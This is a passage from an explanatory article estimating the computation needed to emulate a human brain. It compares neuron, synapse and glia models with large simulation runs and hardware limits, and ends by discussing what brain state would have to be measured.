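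These results are impressive but not fully independent tests of the model, because the group used microscope images to constrain how the cell grew and repeatedly refined the simulations by comparing them with experiments. The model also leaves out some molecular interactions. Still, the work shows that researchers can simulate a complete living cell for its whole life without following its atoms, if they know its parts and reactions well enough.

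### From a minimal cell to a neuron

JCVI-syn3A has a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres, so a neuron of 6,000 cubic micrometres is around 180,000 times larger. On two GPUs, the simulated cell ran about 80 times slower than a real one. If the computation needed grew in proportion to volume, simulating a neuron at the same speed would take 360,000 GPUs, and simulating a brain would take nearly 10^17. If each GPU performs 10^13 operations a second, simulating a brain in real time would take roughly 10^32 FLOP/s. This is 13 orders of magnitude less than the atom-by-atom estimate, but an exascale computer would still need about three million years to simulate one second.

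Neurons also have a greater variety of parts than JCVI-syn3A, which makes 452 kinds of protein. The roadmap cites a database of about 3,000 human proteins related to synapses alone, though many of them probably play no part in signalling. It also counts about 200 chemical species involved in changing the strength of synapses. Many proteins have several places where an enzyme can attach a phosphate group. A protein with ten such places has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states, and each state may react differently.

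A model needs less computation if it tracks the amount of each chemical in a small region instead of every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation including the brain's metabolism would need 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. An exascale machine would take about four months to simulate one second of brain activity this way.

The amount of each chemical is a poor guide when only a few molecules are present. A synapse might store a memory using a set of reactions that acts as a switch, staying on or off. The roadmap cites simulations in which such switches were stable in larger volumes but not below a cubic micrometre, where chance changes in the number of molecules flipped them. Many synapses are smaller than this. Sandberg and Bostrom think real synapses probably stay reliable by holding molecules together in clusters or against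 membranes, and that a model might need only the statistics of these clusters.

### A particle model of a synapse

Neuroscientists have used particle models to study single synapses for decades. One widely used program, MCell, releases individual neurotransmitter molecules into a three-dimensional model of a synapse, moves each one in random steps without using a grid of cubes, and tracks which receptors they bind to. Researchers can then add up the channels that open to get an electric current and compare it with recordings from real cells.

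In 2005, Jay Coggan, Thomas Bartol and colleagues used MCell to simulate a synapse in the chick ciliary ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that helps control the eye. They took its shape from electron microscope images and simulated the release of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine at different places. The simulated currents matched the recorded ones only if most of the release happened away from the specialised sites where neuroscientists expected it. A model that reduced the synapse to a single number for its strength could have reproduced the size of the current without showing where the acetylcholine was released.

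## What simulating every neuron would cost

Models of large networks usually reduce each synapse to one or a few numbers and describe each neuron with a handful of equations. The amount of computation then depends on the brain's 86 billion neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses instead of its 10^26 atoms. For the simplest models, the largest computers can already do the arithmetic fast enough to keep pace with a real brain. Storing the synapses and delivering the spikes is harder, and neuroscientists disagree about how simple the model neurons can be.

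### Neurons as points

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the cheapest spiking model in wide use. It is a point neuron, so it has no shape or size, and its only variable is the voltage V across its membrane:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

The input current I pushes the voltage V up or down, and V leaks back towards its resting value V_rest over a time τ, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds. R is the membrane's electrical resistance. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

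If the programmer combines the constants and rescales the current, the new voltage after each step is V + I + a − bV. That takes four arithmetic operations, plus a comparison with the threshold. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, therefore counts four operations per millisecond, using one-millisecond steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40, because shorter steps and more accurate methods require more operations.

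Izhikevich compared 11 models against 20 kinds of behaviour seen in real neurons. The leaky integrate-and-fire model can fire steadily, fire faster when the input is stronger, and add up its inputs. It can't fire in bursts, gradually slow its firing under a constant input, or fire when an inhibitory input stops. Izhikevich called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations" for anyone who doesn't need its simple mathematics. His own model has a second variable, u, which stands for the cell's recovery after a spike:

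dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

When V reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets V to c and adds d to u. With different values of a, b, c and d, these two equations can produce all 20 behaviours, and each simulated millisecond takes 13 operations.

Neither model includes ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published one that does in 1952, after measuring currents in the giant axon of the squid:

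C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on V. These equations produce the spike, so the model needs no separate rule for a threshold or a reset. Izhikevich counts 120 operations for each step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per millisecond.

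By these counts, Izhikevich's model needs almost a hundred times less computation than Hodgkin and Huxley's, but most of the difference comes from its longer time steps. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, used time steps short enough to solve each model accurately. The two models then needed about the same amount of computation, and only leaky integrate-and-fire still needed clearly less.

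### Neurons with branches

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. On a real dendrite, two signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same signals would on separate branches. One reason is the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes much current only if a neurotransmitter has bound to it and the local voltage is raised.

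A compartment model can reproduce such effects. It divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours. In an unbranched stretch, segment i gains a current of g(V_{i−1} − V_i) + g(V_{i+1} − V_i) from the segments on either side, where g measures how easily current flows along the fibre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, though detailed models can have thousands.

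The table shows the computation needed to update all 86 billion neurons in real time, excluding synapses. The last two rows assume that each compartment takes as much computation as one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 | 10^15 |
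| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 500 compartments | 600,000 | 5 × 10^19 |

In theory, an exascale computer could run the first four in real time. Simulating 500 compartments per neuron would take it 50 seconds for each second of brain activity.

### Synapses

The simplest model of a synapse takes one addition per arriving spike, which adds a fixed number, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. Real synapses act more gradually, so many models use a conductance that jumps when a spike arrives and then decays over some milliseconds. A model of NMDA receptors also multiplies this conductance by a factor that depends on the receiving neuron's voltage.

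Synapses also change with use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's pool of resources, which refills within seconds. Rules for long-term learning change the weight itself. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the opposite order.

Each of these refinements adds only a few operations per update. Because each neuron has a thousand or more synapses, the total number of operations depends far more on how often the program updates each synapse.

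### The human total, worked twice

If the program updates every synapse at every time step, and each step is 0.1 milliseconds, it updates each synapse 10^4 times per second. For 10^14 synapses, that is 10^18 updates per second. At one operation per update, the simulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the full speed of an exascale computer. Either ten operations per update or 10^15 synapses would raise this to 10^19 FLOP/s.

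Nearly all of these updates are unnecessary, because most neurons are silent most of the time. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. He bases this range mainly on the brain's energy use. By one calculation he cites, cortical neurons averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

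At one spike per second, a given synapse receives a spike in only one of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating the synapses then takes 10^14 × 1 = 10^14 operations per second, ten thousand times fewer than before. At 0.1 spikes per second, it takes 10^13.

Skipping steps doesn't have to make the simulation less accurate. If a synapse's resources recover exponentially, the program can work out their level x after a gap of any length t from their level x₀ at the start:

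x = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ)

Decaying conductances are just as easy to handle, because the program can keep a single running total for all the synapses on a neuron that share a decay time. The saving in computation is smaller for learning rules that depend on the local voltage or calcium level, which keep changing between spikes.

The neurons still need regular updates because their voltages change constantly. In an event-driven simulation, they therefore account for most of the arithmetic, even though synapses outnumber them a thousand to one. With leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the total is between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a few hundred to a few thousand times less than updating every synapse at every step would take.

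### Carlsmith's estimate from the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He made several estimates, including some based on how well artificial systems perform tasks. The estimate he found most plausible is based on the brain's mechanisms. He assumed that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. Under that assumption, a model that reproduces those signals correctly can leave out everything else in the cell.

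His budget has four parts:

- **Synapses.** Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations each, they cost 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Firing decisions.** The cost is 10^13 FLOP/s if one simple operation every 10 milliseconds is enough for each neuron, and 10^17 if each needs a Hodgkin-Huxley model.
- **Learning.** Most of the learning methods he considered multiply the cost by a small factor. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles it.
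- **Other signals.** These include slow chemical messengers and glia, and he expects them to add comparatively little.

The range for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match human performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers.

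Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is close to the event-driven total above, but the two aren't independent, since both start from the same counts of neurons, synapses and spikes. Carlsmith was also estimating the computation needed for a program to perform as well as a brain, "given the right software", whereas an emulation has to reproduce what the brain's own cells do and may need more.

Dendrites were his largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to think they add little computation. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 more operations to decide whether to fire, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are divided among 10 branches, and each branch applies its own 10-operation rule to its 100 inputs before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't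 have more branches than inputs, so even the most elaborate version needs about 11 times as many operations as the point neuron.

Carlsmith points out that this compares dendrites with a model that processes every input at every time step. An event-driven program doesn't do that. If such a program had to apply 100 or 1,000 branch rules per neuron at each step, the total could rise by the same factor.

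### How complex is one cortical neuron?

The best-known evidence for a higher estimate is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They started from a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. They fed random spikes into its synapses, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output with millisecond precision. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the output well. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

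Carlsmith calculated that a seven-layer network from the 2020 preprint of this work needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to simulate one neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and an exascale computer would take more than half an hour to simulate one second of its activity.

This network is a poor guide to the minimum computation needed to simulate a neuron. It uses about 2 × 10^7 operations per millisecond, some 30 times as many as the table gives for a cell with 500 compartments. Detailed models contain more kinds of channel than Hodgkin and Huxley's, so the real difference is probably smaller, but it isn't clear that the network needs less computation than the detailed model it imitates. The number of layers measures how hard the cell is for one kind of network to imitate, which doesn't imply that the cell can do whatever such a network can do. Carlsmith compares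 this to a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may take one.

In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, whose internal variables fade at different speeds. It matched the same detailed cell with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, while the deep network had millions. If a program uses each of those numbers for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating a whole brain would take about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the deep network would need.

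A substitute like this only simulates the neuron, since it has no channels or dendrites. But a brain model made of such substitutes could be an emulation at the level of whole neurons, because each one would receive and send the same spikes as the cell it replaced.

Human neurons may be harder to replace than rodent neurons. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortex removed during surgery and found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. In a model, a dendrite with this property could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a standard artificial neuron can't do. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024), Ido Aizenbud and colleagues used deep networks to compare models of rat and human cells. The human cells were significantly more complex,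 mainly because of the size and branching of their dendrites and the properties of their NMDA receptors.

Both lines of work found the complexity in models of cells, and nobody has shown that human abilities depend on it. Most of the brain's neurons are also much simpler than pyramidal cells. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with around four short dendrites each. Multiplying the computation needed to simulate a pyramidal cell by 86 billion therefore overstates the total about fivefold.

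### Memory and the links between chips

Existing machines can reach most of these totals, but large simulations still run slower than real time, mainly because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

When a spike reaches a synapse, a simple model performs one addition. The program must first look up which neuron the synapse leads to, how strong it is and how long the signal takes to arrive. This information might take up 8 bytes. An A100, a GPU common in supercomputers, can perform about 2 × 10^13 operations a second but read only about 2 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. It can therefore look up at most 2.5 × 10^11 synapses a second, so the additions use only about 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Look-ups are slower in practice because the synapses that need updating are scattered through memory.

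The gap has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown by a factor of roughly 3, memory speed by 1.6, and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

Memory capacity is also a problem. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, fitted 2.53 billion synapses on each GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would fill nearly 40,000 such GPUs. Izhikevich once ran a brain-sized model whose synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He avoided storing them by having his program regenerate all the connections at every time step, which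 is possible only if the wiring follows a formula and the synapses don't learn.

The links between chips matter because a neuron's targets are usually spread over many chips. All the chips must exchange spikes before any can safely continue, and the interval between exchanges cannot be longer than the shortest signal delay in the network. If that delay is 0.1 milliseconds, the chips must exchange spikes at least 10,000 times per simulated second. Adding chips provides more arithmetic capacity and memory but slows each exchange.

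In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both delays by using Graphcore chips, which keep a small amount of very fast memory next to each processor core. They simulated a standard model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. On four chips it ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time. On eight chips, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time.

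The model needed at least four chips, so 10^14 synapses would need about 1.3 million. Each spike delivered to a synapse used 13 billionths of a joule. At 10^14 deliveries a second, a brain-sized version would use 1.3 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts, even if the extra links used no more energy.

### The largest runs

Researchers have nevertheless simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The table lists several large runs whose speeds are known.

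| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | about 32 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |

The researchers generated the wiring in all of these simulations from statistics of varying quality, rather than from a map of the brain's actual connections.

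The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram led in Switzerland, put far more detail into a much smaller network. In 2015 it published a compartment model of around a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model ran on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. To build it, the team packed copies of reconstructed neurons into a virtual block of tissue. A program found where their branches came close enough to touch, then removed most of these contacts until the numbers matched laboratory measurements.

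The model reproduced several findings about electrical activity in cortical tissue, including a switch between synchronised and unsynchronised firing as the calcium level changed. It had no body and performed no task, so it couldn't show whether the detail matters for behaviour. It had less than a two-millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

A 2024 model by Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as a human brain. Its wiring comes from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, which contain well over a million neurons each on average. Scans of nerve fibres gave the probability that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another, but couldn't show which individual neurons were connected.

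According to Golosio and colleagues, the software doesn't store information about individual synapses. This is consistent with the system's total memory, which at 16 gigabytes per GPU came to less than 5 bytes per synapse, barely enough to identify one neuron among 86 billion.

Lu's team adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings of blood flow in the brains of people looking at pictures. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. With further training, the model predicted how strongly the people said the pictures affected them, with a correlation of 0.655. This is the closest any of the human-scale runs has come to a mental task, but it is weak evidence of emulation. The team fitted the model to the same kind of data it then reproduced. Each measurement in a scan also averages over hundreds of thousands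 of neurons, so very different networks of cells could produce the same results.

Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Japan gave its cerebellum model a more specific test. They set the density of each cell type from anatomical studies and connected nearby cells at random, with a probability that fell with distance. They then simulated a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The simulated cerebellum's output cells fired at rates between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 measured in animals. That range is wide, so many incorrect models could pass this test.

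In 2025 Yamazaki's group and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They used compartment models, which represent each neuron in far more detail than Lu's simulation did. The cell properties and the strength of the connections between 86 regions came from the institute's databases, and the program filled in the individual synapses. The model produces cortical activity but doesn't learn, control a body or reproduce any mouse behaviour.

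Golosio and colleagues, from Jülich and several Italian institutes, work on storing every synapse individually at human scale. Their macaque model represents each of 32 visual areas with a one-square-millimetre patch, and its wiring is based partly on studies that traced nerve fibres. The model reproduces the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys.

The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They connected it entirely at random, with 11,250 inputs per neuron, because they wanted to measure speed and memory. From those measurements they calculated that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has, and 10^14 synapses. They extrapolated this from a network with about a hundredth as many neurons. The calculation covers only whether the larger network would fit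 in memory, and a randomly connected network does not compute anything in particular.

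## What glia and chemical signals add

Models that contain only spiking neurons and chemical synapses leave out several other ways in which brain cells affect one another:

- Astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, detect chemicals that neurons release and respond by releasing chemicals of their own.
- Neuromodulators spread through the fluid between cells and change how neurons and synapses behave. They include monoamines, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids.
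- Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly, so current can flow between them without a neurotransmitter.
- The currents of active neurons create weak electric fields, which slightly change the voltage of other neurons nearby.
- A cell's activity affects which of its genes it uses to make proteins. Over minutes to days, this alters its channels and synapses.

These signals can greatly affect behaviour even if they add as little computation as Carlsmith expected. The best evidence of this comes from astrocytes.

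### Glia that make a fish give up

Astrocytes signal through rises in their internal calcium concentration, not through spikes. A rise can stay within one fine branch or spread through the whole cell, and it lasts from several hundred milliseconds to minutes. The branches wrap around synapses. Estimates of how many synapses one astrocyte contacts range from about 100,000 to more than a million.

In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues showed that similar cells in larval zebrafish, called radial astroglia, help control the decision to stop swimming. A zebrafish larva tries to hold its position by swimming along with moving scenery. The researchers held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected a moving pattern beneath them. Normally the pattern responded to the tail's movements as if the fish were swimming forwards. When the researchers switched this response off, the fish swam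 harder for a while and then stopped for tens of seconds. Failed swims made certain neurons release noradrenaline, which raised calcium in the glia, and the glia activated neurons that suppress swimming. Blocking the glial response made the fish less likely to give up, and activating the glia directly made them stop.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the glia signal to the neurons that stop the fish. (Norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline.) The glia release ATP, which cells also use as fuel. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which activates the neurons. The glia released ATP even when the team silenced the neurons and stimulated only the glia. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish less likely to give up. A drug that abolished the glia's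 calcium response to noradrenaline also reduced giving up, but it didn't affect the burst of harder swimming beforehand. Noradrenaline therefore has a fast effect, harder swimming, that doesn't depend on glial calcium, and a delayed effect, giving up, that does.

A second study published in Science in 2025 found a similar pathway in mice. An earlier version, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports recordings from slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Noradrenaline weakened the synapses there, an effect known for decades. It still did so after the researchers used a virus to delete the relevant noradrenaline receptor from neurons, but it had no effect on the synapses after they deleted the receptor from astrocytes. Both deletions were incomplete. A DNA test found 46% less of the intact gene in the treated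 neurons and 37% less in the treated astrocytes. Leftover receptors probably don't explain the difference, because the astrocytes lost less of the gene and the effect still disappeared.

The third study, by Kevin Guttenplan, Marc Freeman and colleagues, used nerve cords from fruit fly larvae. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* reports that the astrocytes did not respond to dopamine and three other neurotransmitters until the researchers exposed them to the fly equivalent of noradrenaline. The astrocytes then put more dopamine receptors on their surface and began to respond.

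Together the three studies are strong evidence that a model without astrocytes would get some behaviour wrong. A simulated zebrafish without glia might never stop its futile swimming. The mouse study is weaker evidence about behaviour because it used slices of hippocampus rather than whole animals.

### Do astrocytes release glutamate?

Adenosine acts over seconds. In the mouse slices, stimulating the fibres that release noradrenaline weakened synapses within 20 seconds, and the effect wore off within two minutes after the stimulation ended. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, acts much faster. If astrocytes release it quickly at particular synapses, a simulation would have to track the astrocytes in much finer detail.

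Neuroscientists have long disagreed about this. Neurons use proteins called vesicular glutamate transporters to pack glutamate into small sacs called vesicles. Several groups had reported the same transporters in astrocytes. *Lack of evidence for vesicular glutamate transporter expression in mouse astrocytes* (2013) objected that those reports relied largely on antibody staining.

de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, proposed that both sides had been partly right, because only some astrocytes release glutamate. They combined eight sets of data on gene activity in the mouse hippocampus and found nine groups of astrocytes, one of which had the genes for releasing glutamate as neurons do. They then tested 24 astrocytes in slices, using a drug that raises calcium in specially modified cells, while other drugs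 blocked signals from neurons. Nine of the 24 reliably released glutamate in less than a second, at small, fixed spots. When the researchers deleted one of the transporters from astrocytes, only three of 24 responded. Stimulating one of the astrocytes' natural receptors instead produced a response in 6 of 18 cells.

The gene data alone is weak evidence. *Neuronal ambient RNA contamination causes misinterpreted and masked cell types* (2022) showed that stray RNA from neurons contaminates such data for every type of glia unless researchers physically separate the cells first. But de Ceglia and colleagues also found the RNA in intact tissue, in astrocytes whose nuclei were separate from any neuron, and contamination can't explain the glutamate release they saw. It is less certain how much this release matters. *The Active Astrocyte*, a review, notes that neurons have several orders of magnitude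 more glutamate vesicles than astrocytes do. Transporters all over the surface of astrocytes also remove glutamate, so whatever astrocytes release probably doesn't spread far.

### A theory of memory in astrocytes

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, a theoretical paper that the journal PNAS published in 2025, propose a much larger role for astrocytes. In their model, the calcium level p_ij in the astrocyte branch around the synapse between neurons i and j follows the equation

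τ_p dp_ij/dt = −γp_ij + Σ_kl T_ijkl ψ(p_kl) + κ(s_ij) + d_ij

The first term on the right represents calcium leaking away at a rate γ. The sum adds the influence of every other branch of the same astrocyte, and T_ijkl is the strength of the link from the branch at synapse kl to the branch at synapse ij. The synapse itself, whose state is s_ij, contributes κ(s_ij), and d_ij is a constant background signal, such as one from a neuromodulator. The functions ψ and κ are fixed, and τ_p sets how quickly the calcium level changes. The calcium level also affects the synapse's strength, so distant synapses can influence one another through the astrocyte.

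The network is an associative memory, which recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. With N neurons, it has about N² synapses and N² astrocyte branches, and it can store on the order of N³ patterns. The number of patterns per unit (neuron, synapse or branch) therefore grows in proportion to N, whereas it stayed constant in an earlier biologically plausible design.

The comparison includes units but leaves out the links between them. Storing N³ patterns requires links between every pair of branches, or about N⁴ links, each with its own value of T. Each pattern contains N bits, so the network stores about N⁴ bits in total. That is roughly one bit per link, the same as in a traditional memory network. Astrocytes would add memory because they add a huge number of adjustable links.

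Computer tests confirmed that the mathematics works. The network stored 25 small images and retrieved the right ones, and a less symmetrical version filled in pictures with about 40% of their pixels hidden. These tests aren't evidence that real astrocytes store memories. Kozachkov and colleagues left future experiments to determine whether branches inside an astrocyte communicate in such detail. They predict that hindering calcium from moving inside astrocytes would significantly impair recall.

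### Signals that a wiring diagram misses

Neuropeptides can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. The most complete map of such signals is for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) treats two neurons as connected if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a matching receptor and their fibres run close enough together. It uses 92 peptide-receptor gene pairs, chosen from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations.

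The map of the worm's peptide signals contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, even when it includes only signals between neurons with fibres in the same bundle. Synapses provide only 2.5%, and monoamines 2.4%. Only 5% of the neuron pairs that peptides connect also share a chemical synapse. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses at all, so they look isolated in a wiring diagram, but peptides connect them to much of the nervous system.

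The map shows possible signals, not observed ones. A neuron may rarely release a peptide that it can make, and a peptide that activates a receptor in a dish may never reach it in the animal. To limit false connections, the team used a strict threshold for gene activity, which probably also removed some real ones. Mammals may have similarly dense networks, since most and perhaps all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them.

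### What these signals would cost to compute

Gap junctions and electric fields are fast, but their physics is simple. The current through a gap junction is g(V_j − V_i), as it is between two compartments of one neuron. It flows all the time, so a program can't calculate it only when a neuron spikes. Electric fields usually have small effects. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues found that fields in slices of rat cortex changed a resting neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt. Slow fields could still strongly influence when neurons fired, so a model may have to include them to predict spike times accurately.

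The table gives rough computing requirements for simulating a human brain in real time. Most quantities in the middle column are assumptions chosen to show the scale, because nobody has measured them.

| Process | Assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes | 10^14 synapses, one compartment per 100 synapses, 100 operations, 10 updates a second | 10^15 |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | 100 substances, one cube of tissue per neuron, 10 operations, 10 updates a second | 9 × 10^14 |
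| Gap junctions | 10 per neuron, 3 operations, 1,000 updates a second | 3 × 10^15 |
| Electric fields | cubes 0.1 mm wide, 300 operations, 1,000 updates a second | 4 × 10^14 |
| Gene expression | 20,000 genes in every neuron and glial cell, 10 operations, one update a minute | 6 × 10^14 |

The total is about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is more than an event-driven simulation of the simplest neurons needs (4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s), but less than a tenth of the total for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and less than 1% of an exascale computer's speed.

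Astrocytes need little computation in this estimate because they are slow. A program that updates them 10 times a second does a thousandth as many updates as one that uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Their contact with so many synapses also adds little, because the program needs only one addition to add each arriving spike to the astrocyte's input and one multiplication to adjust the spike's effect. At 10^14 spikes a second, these operations take 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

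The estimate would be overturned if astrocytes were found to release glutamate rapidly at individual synapses across much of the brain. If every synapse needed its own astrocyte compartment with 1,000 updates a second, the computation required would rise to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the speed of an exascale computer. The results of de Ceglia and colleagues fall well short of showing such a need, because most of the cells they tested released no detectable glutamate and a program could handle occasional releases as separate events.

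The other possibility is that astrocyte branches have the dense, adjustable links that Kozachkov and colleagues propose. If each of 10^14 branches had links to a million others, with one multiplication and one addition per link, 10 updates a second would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An exascale computer would need over half an hour to simulate one second of this activity. The program would also have to store 10^20 link strengths, a million times the number of synapses. If calcium only diffuses between neighbouring branches, each branch has just a few links and the original estimate still holds.

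### The cost in unknown parameters

A program could imitate a fish's decision to give up by tracking a single number that rises after each failed swim and fades over tens of seconds. The simulated fish stops swimming when the number passes a threshold. This takes almost no computation, but nobody could have written the rule from a wiring diagram, which doesn't show that the glia respond to noradrenaline or that the neurons respond to adenosine.

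The same chemical can also have different effects in different places. In the zebrafish, adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming, through the A2B receptor. In the mouse hippocampus, it acts through the A1 receptor and makes neurons release less neurotransmitter. In the fly larvae, astrocytes with raised calcium made neurons more active, whereas earlier studies had found that they made neurons less active. Guttenplan told The Transmitter that the effects of calcium are less clear in astrocytes than in neurons.

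*Analysis of Network Models with Neuron-Astrocyte Interactions*, a review, found that only about a third of such models include astrocytes releasing chemicals. None simulates release from vesicles in detail, mainly because the exact mechanism is unknown.

If each of 86 billion neurons had its own levels of 100 different receptors, a model would need 8.6 × 10^12 values for the receptors alone. That is fewer than the number of synapses, but images of the wiring don't show these values. If all cells of one type shared the same values, a model with 3,000 types would need only 300,000. The fly experiments suggest that fixed values won't always be enough, because the astrocytes changed their dopamine receptors after exposure to another chemical. A model of those cells would also need the rule that governs the change.

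## What would have to be measured in a brain

The laws of physics determine how a brain changes from one moment to the next, but not what state it starts in. In the notation of Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, these laws are the rule f, which a computer can calculate according to premise 2. Simulating a particular brain also requires x(0), the state of that brain when the simulation begins. For example, the brains of a Korean speaker and a Portuguese speaker follow the same f but differ in their states.

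This doesn't refute the claim that machine intelligence is possible in principle. Some list of numbers describes a working brain closely enough, even if nobody knows them. But it matters for step 5, because numbers chosen at random would almost certainly not describe a working brain.

Part of the brain's state doesn't have to be measured. Water molecules rearrange themselves within trillionths of a second, so a program can place them at random, following statistics from thermodynamics. The wiring, the strengths of the synapses and the number of ion channels in each stretch of membrane do have to be measured, because they last much longer and differ from one brain to the next.

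### Copying a person or making a working brain

Memories and skills probably depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, so copying a particular person requires a map of that person's own synapses. General facts, such as how a type of ion channel responds to voltage, can come from studying other people or animals.

The argument for machine intelligence requires only that researchers can make any working human-like brain, which they could do by combining data from many brains. Writing for Asimov Press, Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 brain emulation report, expects the first emulations to be generic for this reason.

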